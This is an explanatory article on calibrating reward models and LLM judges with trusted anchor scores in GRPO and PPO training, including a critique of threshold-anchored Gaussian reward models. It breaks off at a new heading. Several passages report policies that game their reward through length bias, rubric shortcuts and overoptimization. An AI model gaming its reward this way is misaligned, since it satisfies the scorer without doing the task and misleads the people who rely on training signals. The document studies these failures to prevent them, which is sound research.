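# Calibrating learned judges with a small set of trusted scores in reinforcement learning

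## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and how the score goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, an evaluator scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A few lines of code can score an answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or a program with unit tests. Medical advice, essays and research summaries have no such check, so developers of language models often have a second model, called the judge, score the outputs, and use its score as the reward.

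Judges come in two main forms. A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the response and grading instructions, such as a list of criteria (a rubric), and returns a verdict. Both substitute for a source that is harder to consult, such as a physician or an answer key. Both make mistakes, and these matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation because the algorithm keeps moving the model being trained toward whatever the judge scores highly.

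One remedy is to correct the judge using better scores for a small number of outputs. These trusted scores can come from an expert, an answer key or a stronger model. An output with a trusted score or another trusted label is called an anchor. How much a few dozen or a few hundred anchors can help depends on the kind of error the judge makes, because common training algorithms cancel some errors on their own but let others affect what the model learns.

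### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts and the policy writes several outputs for each, which differ because it samples words at random. The judge scores each output, and the algorithm converts the score into an advantage, which is positive if the output scored above some baseline and negative if it scored below it. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that the words in outputs with positive advantages become more probable and the words in outputs with negative advantages become less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The next step uses the updated policy.

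*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives a standard form of this loop. Human labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the policy against the reward model with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. The reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts. The 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage had no human labels, so at that stage the labelers' opinions reached the policy only through the reward model's scores. The training objective also penalized KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point.

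### Scores, preferences and a free constant

Pointwise scoring gives one output a score on a fixed scale, such as 0.7 out of 1. A pairwise preference records which of two outputs to the same prompt is better, but not how good either one is.

The two kinds of label lead to different judges. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, describe the usual recipes. With absolute ratings, developers fit the reward model by regression, which minimises the squared difference between its output and the rating. With preferences, they usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards into a probability:

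P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, A wins with probability 0.73. Adding a constant c to both rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c), which cancels, so the probability stays at 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 therefore fit the labels exactly as well as rewards of 2 and 1. Because the formula depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B), no amount of preference data can determine the constant.

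The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since each comparison stays within one prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as an equivalence: two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences. They also lead to the same best policy when the objective is reward minus a KL penalty. So for finding the best policy on each prompt, the missing constant does no harm. It does mean that a reward of 3.1 has no meaning by itself, and that 3.1 on one prompt may go to a worse answer than 1.4 on another. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their reward model so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. That settles one overall constant and leaves the differences between prompts where they were. (Labels that record whether an output clears a threshold can supply a real zero point,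 which is the idea behind a Gaussian reward model.)

Preference labels do constrain the scale of a Bradley-Terry model's rewards. Doubling both rewards in the example doubles the gap to 2 and raises the preference probability from 0.73 to 0.88. But this scale measures labeler agreement. A gap of 1 means that labelers prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, which need not match any scale of quality that an expert would use.

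### Calibration

A judge is calibrated when its scores match what they are meant to measure. If the score is a probability of being correct, about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 should be correct. If it is a rating out of ten, an expert's ratings of the outputs scored 7 should average about 7.

Two measures are common for probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups outputs into bins by score, then averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its fraction correct, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs. Lower is better for both.

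A judge scores ten outputs with known answers. It gives 0.9 to five of them, of which three are correct, and 0.3 to the other five, of which one is correct. The first bin is off by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.2. The Brier score is 0.25. If someone with access to the answers replaces every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.3 with 0.2, the ECE drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.20.

A third judge gives 0.4 to all ten outputs. Four of the ten are correct, so its ECE is also zero, even though its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), which trains a policy on a judge's calibrated probabilities, reports ECE but does not use it to decide any comparison. ECE also depends on the number of bins used to group the scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses ten, while *On Calibration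 of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used fifteen.

That older paper is one reason to hope that a small set of labels might be enough. It found that image and document classifiers with several architectures were miscalibrated, and it corrected most of the error with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single fitted number. More flexible corrections did no better, and fitting one parameter takes little data. It is less clear whether one parameter can fix what is wrong with a reward, and that depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores.

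### Group Relative Policy Optimization

PPO needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward that serves as a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs (64 in that report) and the group's own average becomes the baseline. If output i has score r(i), and the group has mean m and standard deviation s, the advantage is

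A(i) = (r(i) − m) / s

Suppose the judge's error is shared across a group, so that it returns a × r(i) + b instead of r(i) for every output, where a is positive. The group mean becomes a × m + b, and the standard deviation becomes a × s, because adding a constant does not change the spread. The new advantage is (a × r(i) + b − a × m − b) / (a × s). The a's and b's cancel, leaving the old advantage, (r(i) − m) / s. The updates stay the same even if a and b differ for every prompt and training step, as long as they are the same within each group. GRPO therefore subtracts the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves free, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that the method suits reward models trained on comparisons on the same question.

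If four outputs have trusted scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A judge that adds 0.1 to every score produces the same advantages. A judge that scores three outputs correctly but gives the third 0.9 instead of 0.6 produces −1.31, −0.61, 1.14 and 0.79. The third output now has the largest advantage, so the policy moves further toward it than toward the fourth, which has the highest trusted score.

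Implementations usually guard against division by zero. *OR Else* (2026), for instance, uses the larger of s and a small constant as the denominator. If a judge's scores are so close together that s falls below that constant, the scale of the scores no longer cancels and the updates shrink. Some code also computes s with one less than the group size in the denominator, which changes the 1.34 above to 1.16 and scales the other advantages by the same factor.

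### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by s, so the advantage is just r(i) − m. A shared offset still cancels, but a shared scale does not, so if the judge halves all its scores, the advantages halve too. If this happens on every prompt, the effect is close to lowering the learning rate, and a standard optimiser such as Adam undoes much of it. If it happens only on some prompts, for example because the judge's scores vary less on legal questions, those prompts lose influence over the policy. The leave-one-out method RLOO behaves the same way because its advantage equals Dr. GRPO's up to a fixed factor, as the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

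Dividing by s gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which is the reason for dropping it. For eight outputs with rewards of 1 or 0, s is 0.33 in a group with seven successes and one failure and 0.5 in an even split, so the division scales up the lopsided group more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that nearly decided prompts get larger advantages than contested ones. That is true of the lone failure, which gets −2.65 compared with −1 in the even split, but not of the group as a whole, since the seven successes get only 0.38 each. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) states the effect exactly, as the weight on a small improvement in the success rate p. This weight is 1 at every p without the division, but with it the weight is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at an even split, about 3 at seven out of eight, and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or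 1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the field, notes that removing the extra weight reduces the influence of questions the policy nearly always fails but occasionally answers correctly, and those rare successes may be the most useful answers in the batch.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also affects how much a judge's calibration matters. With the division, a group with scores of 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52 yields updates as large as a group that runs from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the judge scored the first group's responses almost equally. Without the division, small score differences produce small updates. Agnihotri and Kapoor train with the Dr. GRPO loss so that their calibrated probability enters the update on its own scale. Under standard GRPO, much of the work of calibrating that scale would have been wasted.

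### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Each row below starts from the same four outputs and applies a different error.

| Error in the judge | Scores | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.30, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30 |
| Offset of 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.30, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30 |
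| Scale halved | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 |
| Bunching near the top | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.025, −0.025, −0.025, 0.075 |
| Bonus for length on the third output | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 | −1.31, −0.61, 1.14, 0.79 | −0.375, −0.175, 0.325, 0.225 |
| Judge drops by 0.3 halfway through the group | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 | −0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.15 |

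Errors in offset and scale are the easiest to correct with anchors, but they need correction least under GRPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that raw reward model outputs have arbitrary scale and offset, and recommends subtracting the mean before training, which GRPO already does.

The point also applies beyond straight-line corrections. Recalibrating the earlier judge, which turned its 0.9s into 0.6s and its 0.3s into 0.2s, improved its Brier score by a fifth but would not change a single GRPO update. Any group this judge scores contains only two distinct values, and GRPO gives the same advantages whatever those values are, as long as the higher one stays higher. With three or more distinct scores, a curved correction does change the spacing of the advantages, but it cannot change their order if it is an increasing function of the score alone. To lower the rank of an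 output that the judge overrates, a correction has to use something besides the score, such as the output's length or text.

Scores bunch when a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, such as 9 out of 10. The CogEvol system also ran into score bunching. One problem is that when all the scores in a group tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt on that step. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often this happens in training with groups of eight. Hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, against 5.26 for easy prompts, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to how rarely the hard prompts produced a usable group. Those ties came from groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, not from a judge's bunched scores, but both kinds of tie make every advantage zero.

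The second kind of damage is less visible. Suppose the judge squeezes its scores into the top tenth of the range, so that the four outputs get 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. If the scores are otherwise perfect, GRPO stretches them back out and the squeezing does no harm. But if the judge also overrates the third output by 0.03, the advantages come out at −1.31, −0.61, 1.14 and 0.79, the same as after an error of 0.3 on the full scale, because dividing by s amplifies the noise along with the signal. A fitted curve cannot repair either problem, since it leaves tied scores tied and stretches the noise along with the signal, so the judge itself has to separate the outputs better.

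Errors tied to a feature of the output are more serious. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus random noise, where the bias covers habits such as favouring long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be correct. If the judge adds 0.1 for each extra hundred words and the third output is three hundred words longer than the others, that alone explains its overrated score of 0.9 in the example. If all four outputs were equally long, the bonus would be a shared offset and would cancel, so the bias acts only through differences within a group. Because the policy samples at random, nearly every group contains some long and some short outputs. Each update then pushes the policy toward longer outputs, and the judge's average score rises as they grow.

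Outputs can grow longer even when the judge has no length bias. Standard GRPO divides each output's contribution to the loss by its length. The Dr. GRPO paper shows that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, so a policy can drift toward longer answers even when a perfect answer checker provides the reward. Telling the two causes apart requires anchors whose length varies independently of quality. One simple correction for a judge's length bias, listed in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, is to regress the judge's error on length using these anchors and subtract the fitted effect.

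### When the policy moves

The remaining two errors on the list, policy shift and judge drift, both depend on time. Policy shift occurs when the policy's outputs move away from those the judge was trained on, while the judge stays the same. The judge's errors on the new outputs may be larger or of a different kind, and they alter a GRPO update whenever they differ between outputs in a group. Liu, Xu and colleagues report in their survey that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, and a policy can change the format on its own during training. *DeepSeekMath* had already noted that an old reward model might not be sufficient to supervise the current policy. An anchor set from the start of training has the same weakness, because it describes outputs that the policy no longer writes.

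Bias and shift together produce reward overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which more reward from the judge means strictly less true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and training smaller reward models on its preferences. As the policy was optimized against a small model, the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants.

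The same curve has now appeared with prompted judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model at twenty times the price, also graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. These trusted scores came from a model rather than from physicians. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

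Yang and colleagues reason that if the training judge were merely generous, its curve would sit above the stronger judge's by a constant amount, so one could not fall while the other rose. They therefore look only at whether the gap widens, not at its size, and it grew from 29 to 44 points. They admit that the gap could also widen if the stronger judge's own errors changed along with the policy, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied. Those errors pointed to template-like shortcuts. An offset correction from anchors would have lowered the training judge's curve without changing any of the updates.

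Their remedy deletes a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each step, which makes any one shortcut less reliable. It uses no trusted scores, and it only partly works. With about half the criteria removed, the science run still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. GRPO's invariance holds only when the scores within a group are on a common scale, so all outputs in a group must be scored on the same remaining criteria.

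Judge drift, a change in the score that the judge gives to an identical output, can break that same condition. It can happen when a provider updates the model behind an interface. If the new version is uniformly harsher and scores whole groups, GRPO cancels the difference. If the switch comes partway through a group, the second output in the table overtakes the third only because of when they were scored. An update that changes the judge's preferences, and not only its severity, alters every group from then on. Even drift that GRPO cancels makes the record of the run ambiguous, since a rise in the average reward may then come from the policy or from the judge.

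### Where absolute levels still matter

A developer can ignore the offset and scale of a judge's scores if the pipeline uses only that judge and only feeds its scores into GRPO, one group at a time, but few training pipelines are that simple.

Thresholds are the most common exception. Suppose the reward is 1 for any output that scores at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The trusted scores in the running example give rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and advantages of −0.58 three times and 1.73 once. An offset of 0.1 lifts the third output to the threshold as well, so the rewards become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training then reinforces a mediocre answer as strongly as the best one. GRPO cannot cancel the offset because the threshold is applied first. Data filtering has the same weakness. A pipeline that keeps every output with a score of at least 0.7 for later fine-tuning keeps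 one of these four without the offset and two with it. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which judges software agents that operate a computer through its screen, applies a single threshold across all its benchmarks to decide whether an agent completed its task, so an offset in its scores can change the verdict.

Scale matters again when several rewards are combined. For training, SeekJudge adds a score for the whole attempt to twice the average score of its individual steps, and GRPO normalises only the sum. An offset in either part still cancels, but stretching the scale of one part increases its weight relative to the other. Suppose one output scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for brevity, and a second scores 0.6 for both. The second has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. If the quality judge's scale doubles, the first has the higher total, 1.9 to 1.8, even though each judge still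 ranks the two outputs in the same order.

A judge trained only on pairwise comparisons has the most difficulty comparing outputs across prompts. Developers make such comparisons when they look for the prompts on which a policy is weakest, or when they rank outputs to many different questions and keep the top tenth. Agnihotri and Kapoor argue for calibrated rewards partly because a probability of 0.8, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, means the same thing on every prompt. More ordinary preference labels will not help, because each one compares two outputs to the same prompt, and the unknown constant in that prompt's scores cancels out. Developers need labels that refer to an absolute level.

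## Threshold labels that fix a reward model's zero point and scale

Labels that refer to an absolute level can be coarse. A labeler reads one output and judges whether it meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a higher one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that two such thresholds fix a reward model's zero point and scale, which preferences alone leave undetermined. They then trained reward models this way, using threshold labels from other models instead of people. These reward models did better on most benchmarks, though probably not for the reason the proof gives.

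### A mean and a spread for each output

The method starts from disagreement among annotators. Suppose three out of five prefer response A to response B. A Bradley-Terry model trained on that proportion can represent it only as a small reward gap of 0.41, as if everyone found A slightly better. But the same vote could come from a response that some people like a lot and others dislike.

A Gaussian reward model can represent that difference. For each output it returns a mean r and a spread s. It treats the value that a randomly chosen annotator places on the output as a draw from a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that A wins is

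P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84.

If A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and B has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.8, the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so A wins with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. Adding a constant to both means doesn't change this probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying both means and both spreads by 10 doesn't change it either, because the gap between the means becomes 10 and the denominator becomes √(36 + 64) = 10.

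In general, if we replace every r by c × r + b and every s by c × s, with c positive, the b's cancel in the numerator and the c's cancel between numerator and denominator. Every comparison keeps its probability, so the training loss stays the same and no number of preferences can distinguish one version from another. In a Bradley-Terry model, only the constant b is free because the size of the noise is fixed, but making the spread learnable frees the scale c as well.

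Here too, b and c can differ from prompt to prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a preference method that divides the reward gap by a prompt-specific scale. Preferences alone do not determine that scale, but margins stated in fixed units can recover it under suitable conditions. The margins still do not determine the reward's level, because they describe only gaps between responses.

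### Two thresholds, two equations

Call the low threshold τ1 and the high one τ2. Under the Gaussian model, the probabilities that an output's value exceeds them are

q1 = Φ((r − τ1) / s) and q2 = Φ((r − τ2) / s)

Let z1 and z2 be the distances that Φ converts into q1 and q2. Then r − τ1 = s × z1 and r − τ2 = s × z2. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r and leaves τ2 − τ1 = s × (z1 − z2), so

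s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1

Since the thresholds differ and s is positive, z1 and z2 also differ, and the division is always possible.

If the thresholds are now −1 and 1, and an output exceeds the low one with probability 0.98 and the high one with probability 0.50, then z1 is 2.054 and z2 is 0. The spread is 2 / 2.054, or about 0.97, and the mean is −1 + 0.974 × 2.054 = 1. The mean also follows directly from the second probability, because if half of all annotators value the output above 1, then 1 is the middle of its distribution.

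One threshold would not be enough. A probability of 0.98 of exceeding −1 fits a mean of 1 with a spread of 0.97 and a mean of 0 with a spread of 0.49 equally well. Using both thresholds makes it possible to detect the changes that could not be detected from preferences. Starting from the mean of 1 and spread of 0.97, adding 5 to the mean raises the probability of exceeding 1 from 0.50 to almost 1, and doubling both mean and spread raises it to 0.70.

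The numbers −1 and 1 are a convention, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale. The reward has an absolute meaning only if each number represents the same standard of quality for every output.

The estimated spread is also sensitive to small errors when the thresholds are close together. If they stood at −0.01 and 0.01, the same output would exceed them with probabilities of about 0.850 and 0.845. Underestimating the second probability by half a percentage point would then halve the estimated spread. If the thresholds are too extreme, nearly every output falls on the same side of each one, so the labels carry little information.

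### Training on preferences and thresholds together

The equations take probabilities as given, but a real anchor comes with a single label: below both thresholds, between them, or above both. The reward model has to estimate the probabilities by pooling outputs that look alike to it. Fang and colleagues therefore train on both kinds of data at once, with the joint loss

L = L_pref + λ × L_anchor

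The preference part compares the model's probability that A wins with the fraction of annotators who chose A. The anchor part is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed label. In the worked example, the model gives "below both" a probability of 0.02, "between" 0.48 and "above both" 0.50, so the corresponding losses would be 3.9, 0.73 and 0.69.

In principle, any positive weight λ fixes the zero point and the scale, because the preference loss does not depend on them and the anchors alone determine them. In practice, a very small weight gives the anchors too little influence to estimate much from limited data. A large weight makes the reward model imitate the source of the anchor labels and fit the annotators' preferences less well. The researchers used a weight of 0.1 for language models and chose among weights of 0.01 and below in simulations.

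They also bound the combined error in the estimated mean and in the logarithm of the spread. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

√(1 + 1/λ) × K^(−α/d) + (1/λ) × √((K + t) / n_pref) + √((K + t) / n_anc)

Here n_pref and n_anc are the numbers of preferences and anchors, K is the number of building blocks used to approximate each function, α measures how smooth the true functions are, d is the number of input features, and t sets the confidence level. More building blocks reduce the approximation error but need more data.

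The smaller dataset limits the result. With 10,000 preferences, 100 anchors and a weight of 1, the preferences contribute 0.01 to the bound and the anchors 0.10, leaving out the common factor √(K + t). Doubling the preferences lowers the total from 0.110 to 0.107, while doubling the anchors lowers it to 0.081. If the weight is 0.1 instead, the preference term is ten times larger, so the two contributions are equal. If K grows at the best rate, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset.

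That rate is slow. With 20 features, as in the simulations, and α = 2, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. A Llama model has thousands of features, and they change during training, whereas the theorem assumes they are fixed. The proof also relies on the anchors alone to determine the mean and spread, and requires only that the preferences not make the estimates worse. So it guarantees that the estimates converge, but it doesn't show how few anchors would be enough in practice.

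### Tests on four preference datasets

The experiments used four datasets in which annotators often disagree: MultiPref (about 8,000 comparisons), HelpSteer2 (9,000), HelpSteer3 (20,000) and PersonalLLM (40,000). In PersonalLLM, ten reward models serve as the annotators. The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, replacing the word-prediction layer with two small output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance.

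The anchor labels came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 3 billion parameters, and from two language-model judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judges scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, which were combined in a weighted sum with 25% each for instruction following and factual correctness, 20% for completeness, and 10% each for clarity, conciseness and safety. All three sources scored every candidate response. With two responses per comparison, this gives up to 16,000 anchors for MultiPref alone, so the main results do not come from a small anchor set.

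The comparison models were two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on the vote shares and one on the majority vote, and a Gaussian model without anchors. Two benchmarks tested whether each model gives the better of two responses the higher reward. RewardBench covers areas such as style and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), describes tests from the original's generation as simple classification tasks. PPE-P contains 16,038 human preference pairs, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

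Training on MultiPref produced the clearest gains in RewardBench accuracy:

| Reward model | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 44.7% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 58.6% | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 48.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% |
| Anchored, Skywork labels | 67.0% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Anchored, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels | 55.6% | 78.4% | 80.7% |
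| Anchored, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels | 58.6% | 80.4% | 83.1% |

Elsewhere the advantage is often small. Among 8-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2, the anchored ones scored between 87.6% and 88.8%, and the Gaussian model without anchors scored 88.2%. On PersonalLLM, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels scored 70.3%, a point less than plain Bradley-Terry.

Gains were even smaller on PPE-P, and they became losses on MultiPref with the 3-billion-parameter backbone. There, Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares reached 59.3%, compared with 58.2% for the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels. Another anchored variant reached 56.3%, below even the Gaussian model without anchors (57.7%). With 16,038 test pairs, sampling error is about 0.4 points, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain a 3-point deficit.

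This loss on MultiPref does not recur in the appendix tables. The anchored models beat Bradley-Terry on PPE-P by 0.1 to 1.2 points with 1 billion parameters and by 0.1 to 0.9 points with 8 billion. But the 1-billion-parameter models had smaller losses on other datasets. Both kinds of DeepSeek label gave slightly lower accuracy than Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2, and the DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels also did on HelpSteer3 (58.3% against 59.0%). Fang and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which describes the RewardBench results much better than the PPE-P results.

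The label sources' own accuracy may explain this. On RewardBench, Skywork's model scores 93.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7%, all far above the 71.7% of the 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref. On PPE-P, the two DeepSeek judges score only 59.3% and 57.6%, no better than the Bradley-Terry model. A model gains little from labels whose source is no more accurate than the model itself. The anchored models are not simply copying their source, because they sometimes outscore it. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels on HelpSteer3 scored 83.8% on RewardBench.

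### What the tests leave unmeasured

The non-identifiability proof shows that shifting all the means, or rescaling all the means and spreads together, leaves every pairwise probability unchanged. Accuracy, the Brier score and cross-entropy on pairs depend only on those probabilities, so the benchmark results would be the same even if the anchored model's zero point and scale were completely wrong.

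The gains must come from something else in the anchor labels, and the simplest candidate is the source's judgments of thousands of responses. The comparison does not include a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels or a Gaussian model with one threshold instead of two, either of which would help separate the effect of those judgments from the effect of identification. There is some evidence that the anchors change more than two constants. The predicted mean and spread are strongly correlated without the anchors and less correlated with them, and neither a shift nor a positive rescaling could weaken that correlation.

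The true means and spreads are known only in the simulations. Across 20 simulation runs with different random seeds, the anchored model recovered both better than the models without anchors. The researchers summarized recovery using correlations with the true values, which again ignore offset and scale, but they also plotted the recovered means and spreads.

### Selecting outputs and training a policy

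Two further experiments used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. In best-of-N selection, a 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, supplied the trusted scores for the selected responses, without human evaluation. The anchored models' selections scored higher than those of all the baselines, and the model with Skywork labels did best.

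A developer can also use the spread to select responses, ranking them by a quantile, r + Φ⁻¹(q) × s, instead of by their mean. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so the 25th percentile is r − 0.67 × s. The output from the worked example, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.97, drops to about 0.34, behind a rival with a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3, which gets 0.60. Ranking by lower quantiles selected responses with better trusted scores. Shifting all the means equally, or rescaling the means and spreads together, doesn't change the ranking, so it depends on accurate relative spreads but not on the zero point or the unit.

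The reward models differed more in the PPO experiment than in best-of-N, where the three baselines had performed similarly. When the same Llama trained against the majority-vote Bradley-Terry model or the Gaussian model without anchors, its UltraRM scores soon began to fall, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Policies trained against the anchored models stayed stable.

Scale may account for part of that difference. The listed settings give a single KL weight of 0.02, and if the rewards enter PPO without normalisation, doubling them has the same effect as halving that weight. Majority-vote labels produce larger reward gaps than vote shares do, which would give the policy more incentive to move away from its starting point. Gaps that are too small can also hinder training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward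 model's scores vary little across the policy's outputs, the training objective is nearly flat, however accurate the model is. (This variation is between outputs, whereas the spread s is what a Gaussian model predicts for a single output.) A fairer PPO test would first give all the reward models the same scale on the policy's outputs.

### Fewer anchors and noisier ones

To see how many anchors the method needs, the researchers varied the share of labels available from 10% to 100%, using the 1-billion-parameter backbone. With half of the labels, the anchored models still beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench and lost little accuracy. The researchers base their claim of robustness on this result and draw no conclusion about smaller shares, so the claim does not extend to a small anchor set. For MultiPref, half of the responses is still up to 8,000 labels, and even a tenth is up to 1,600.

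The simulations give less reason to expect a plateau. Performance kept improving as the share of anchor labels used rose from 10% to 100% in a training set of 10,000. When up to 40% of the labels were replaced with wrong ones, accuracy fell gradually, but the anchored model stayed ahead of the plain Gaussian model at every noise level. However, those errors were random, and random errors tend to average out over many labels. A judge that overrates long answers makes the same error repeatedly, so more labels from it reinforce the error.

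### How absolute the scores are

The mathematics assumes that the thresholds have a fixed meaning, but in the experiments the researchers set them from the data. For each source, they subtract the average score over the training responses, then place the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A response labeled "above both" is therefore in the top quarter of its dataset according to that source, but it may still be poor.

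Suppose a judge scores the responses in a strong dataset between 7 and 9, with an average of 8, and those in a weak dataset between 3 and 5, with an average of 4. After centring, an 8.5 from the strong dataset and a 4.5 from the weak one both become 0.5. If the scores are spread in the same way around each average, the two responses get the same label. A reward of zero therefore means about average for this dataset, and the unit is one point on the source's scale. Rewards from a model with Skywork anchors can't be compared with those from a model with DeepSeek anchors without a further conversion.

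Within one dataset, threshold labels can put all prompts on a common scale, which preferences cannot do. The same thresholds apply to every prompt, so a reward of 1 should mean roughly the same on a legal question as on a request for a recipe. This holds only to the extent that the source's own scores are comparable across prompts. Skywork's model learned from preference pairs, which leave the scores on each prompt free to shift by a constant, and cutting its scores at a percentile across all prompts treats those shifts as real differences in quality. There is therefore the least reason to treat its scores as absolute, even though it was the source that gave the best results in best-of-N. The DeepSeek judges at least score each response against a written description, although the centring discards the level they assign.

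The spread has a similar problem. It should describe how much people disagree about an output, and the theory assumes that anchor labels vary with people's opinions. But Skywork's model returns one fixed score for each response, and the DeepSeek judges ran with deliberate randomness turned off. With such labels, once a mean is on the correct side of both thresholds, shrinking the spread always lowers the anchor loss, even if annotators disagree strongly. The preference loss favors a larger spread where votes are split, so the learned spread mixes human disagreement with the reward model's uncertainty about what label its source would give.

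The two-threshold method itself causes none of these limits. Experts could supply the labels by applying two written standards, such as "safe to send to a patient" and "as good as a specialist's answer", to outputs from many prompts. If several experts judged each output, the labels would also reflect real disagreement. The same loss would then tie the reward scale to these external standards. Fang and colleagues allow for human annotators, but a model produced every anchor label in their language-model experiments.

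## Absolute scores in the judge's prompt and in its training

A reward model needs threshold labels because its preference data don't determine the scale of its scores. A language-model judge gets a scale from its prompt, such as 1 to 10, but the prompt may not explain what separates a 6 from an 8. Developers can describe the levels or show a scored example in the prompt, or they can train the judge on numeric scores. Changing the prompt takes far less compute because it doesn't update the model's weights.

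### Describing the levels

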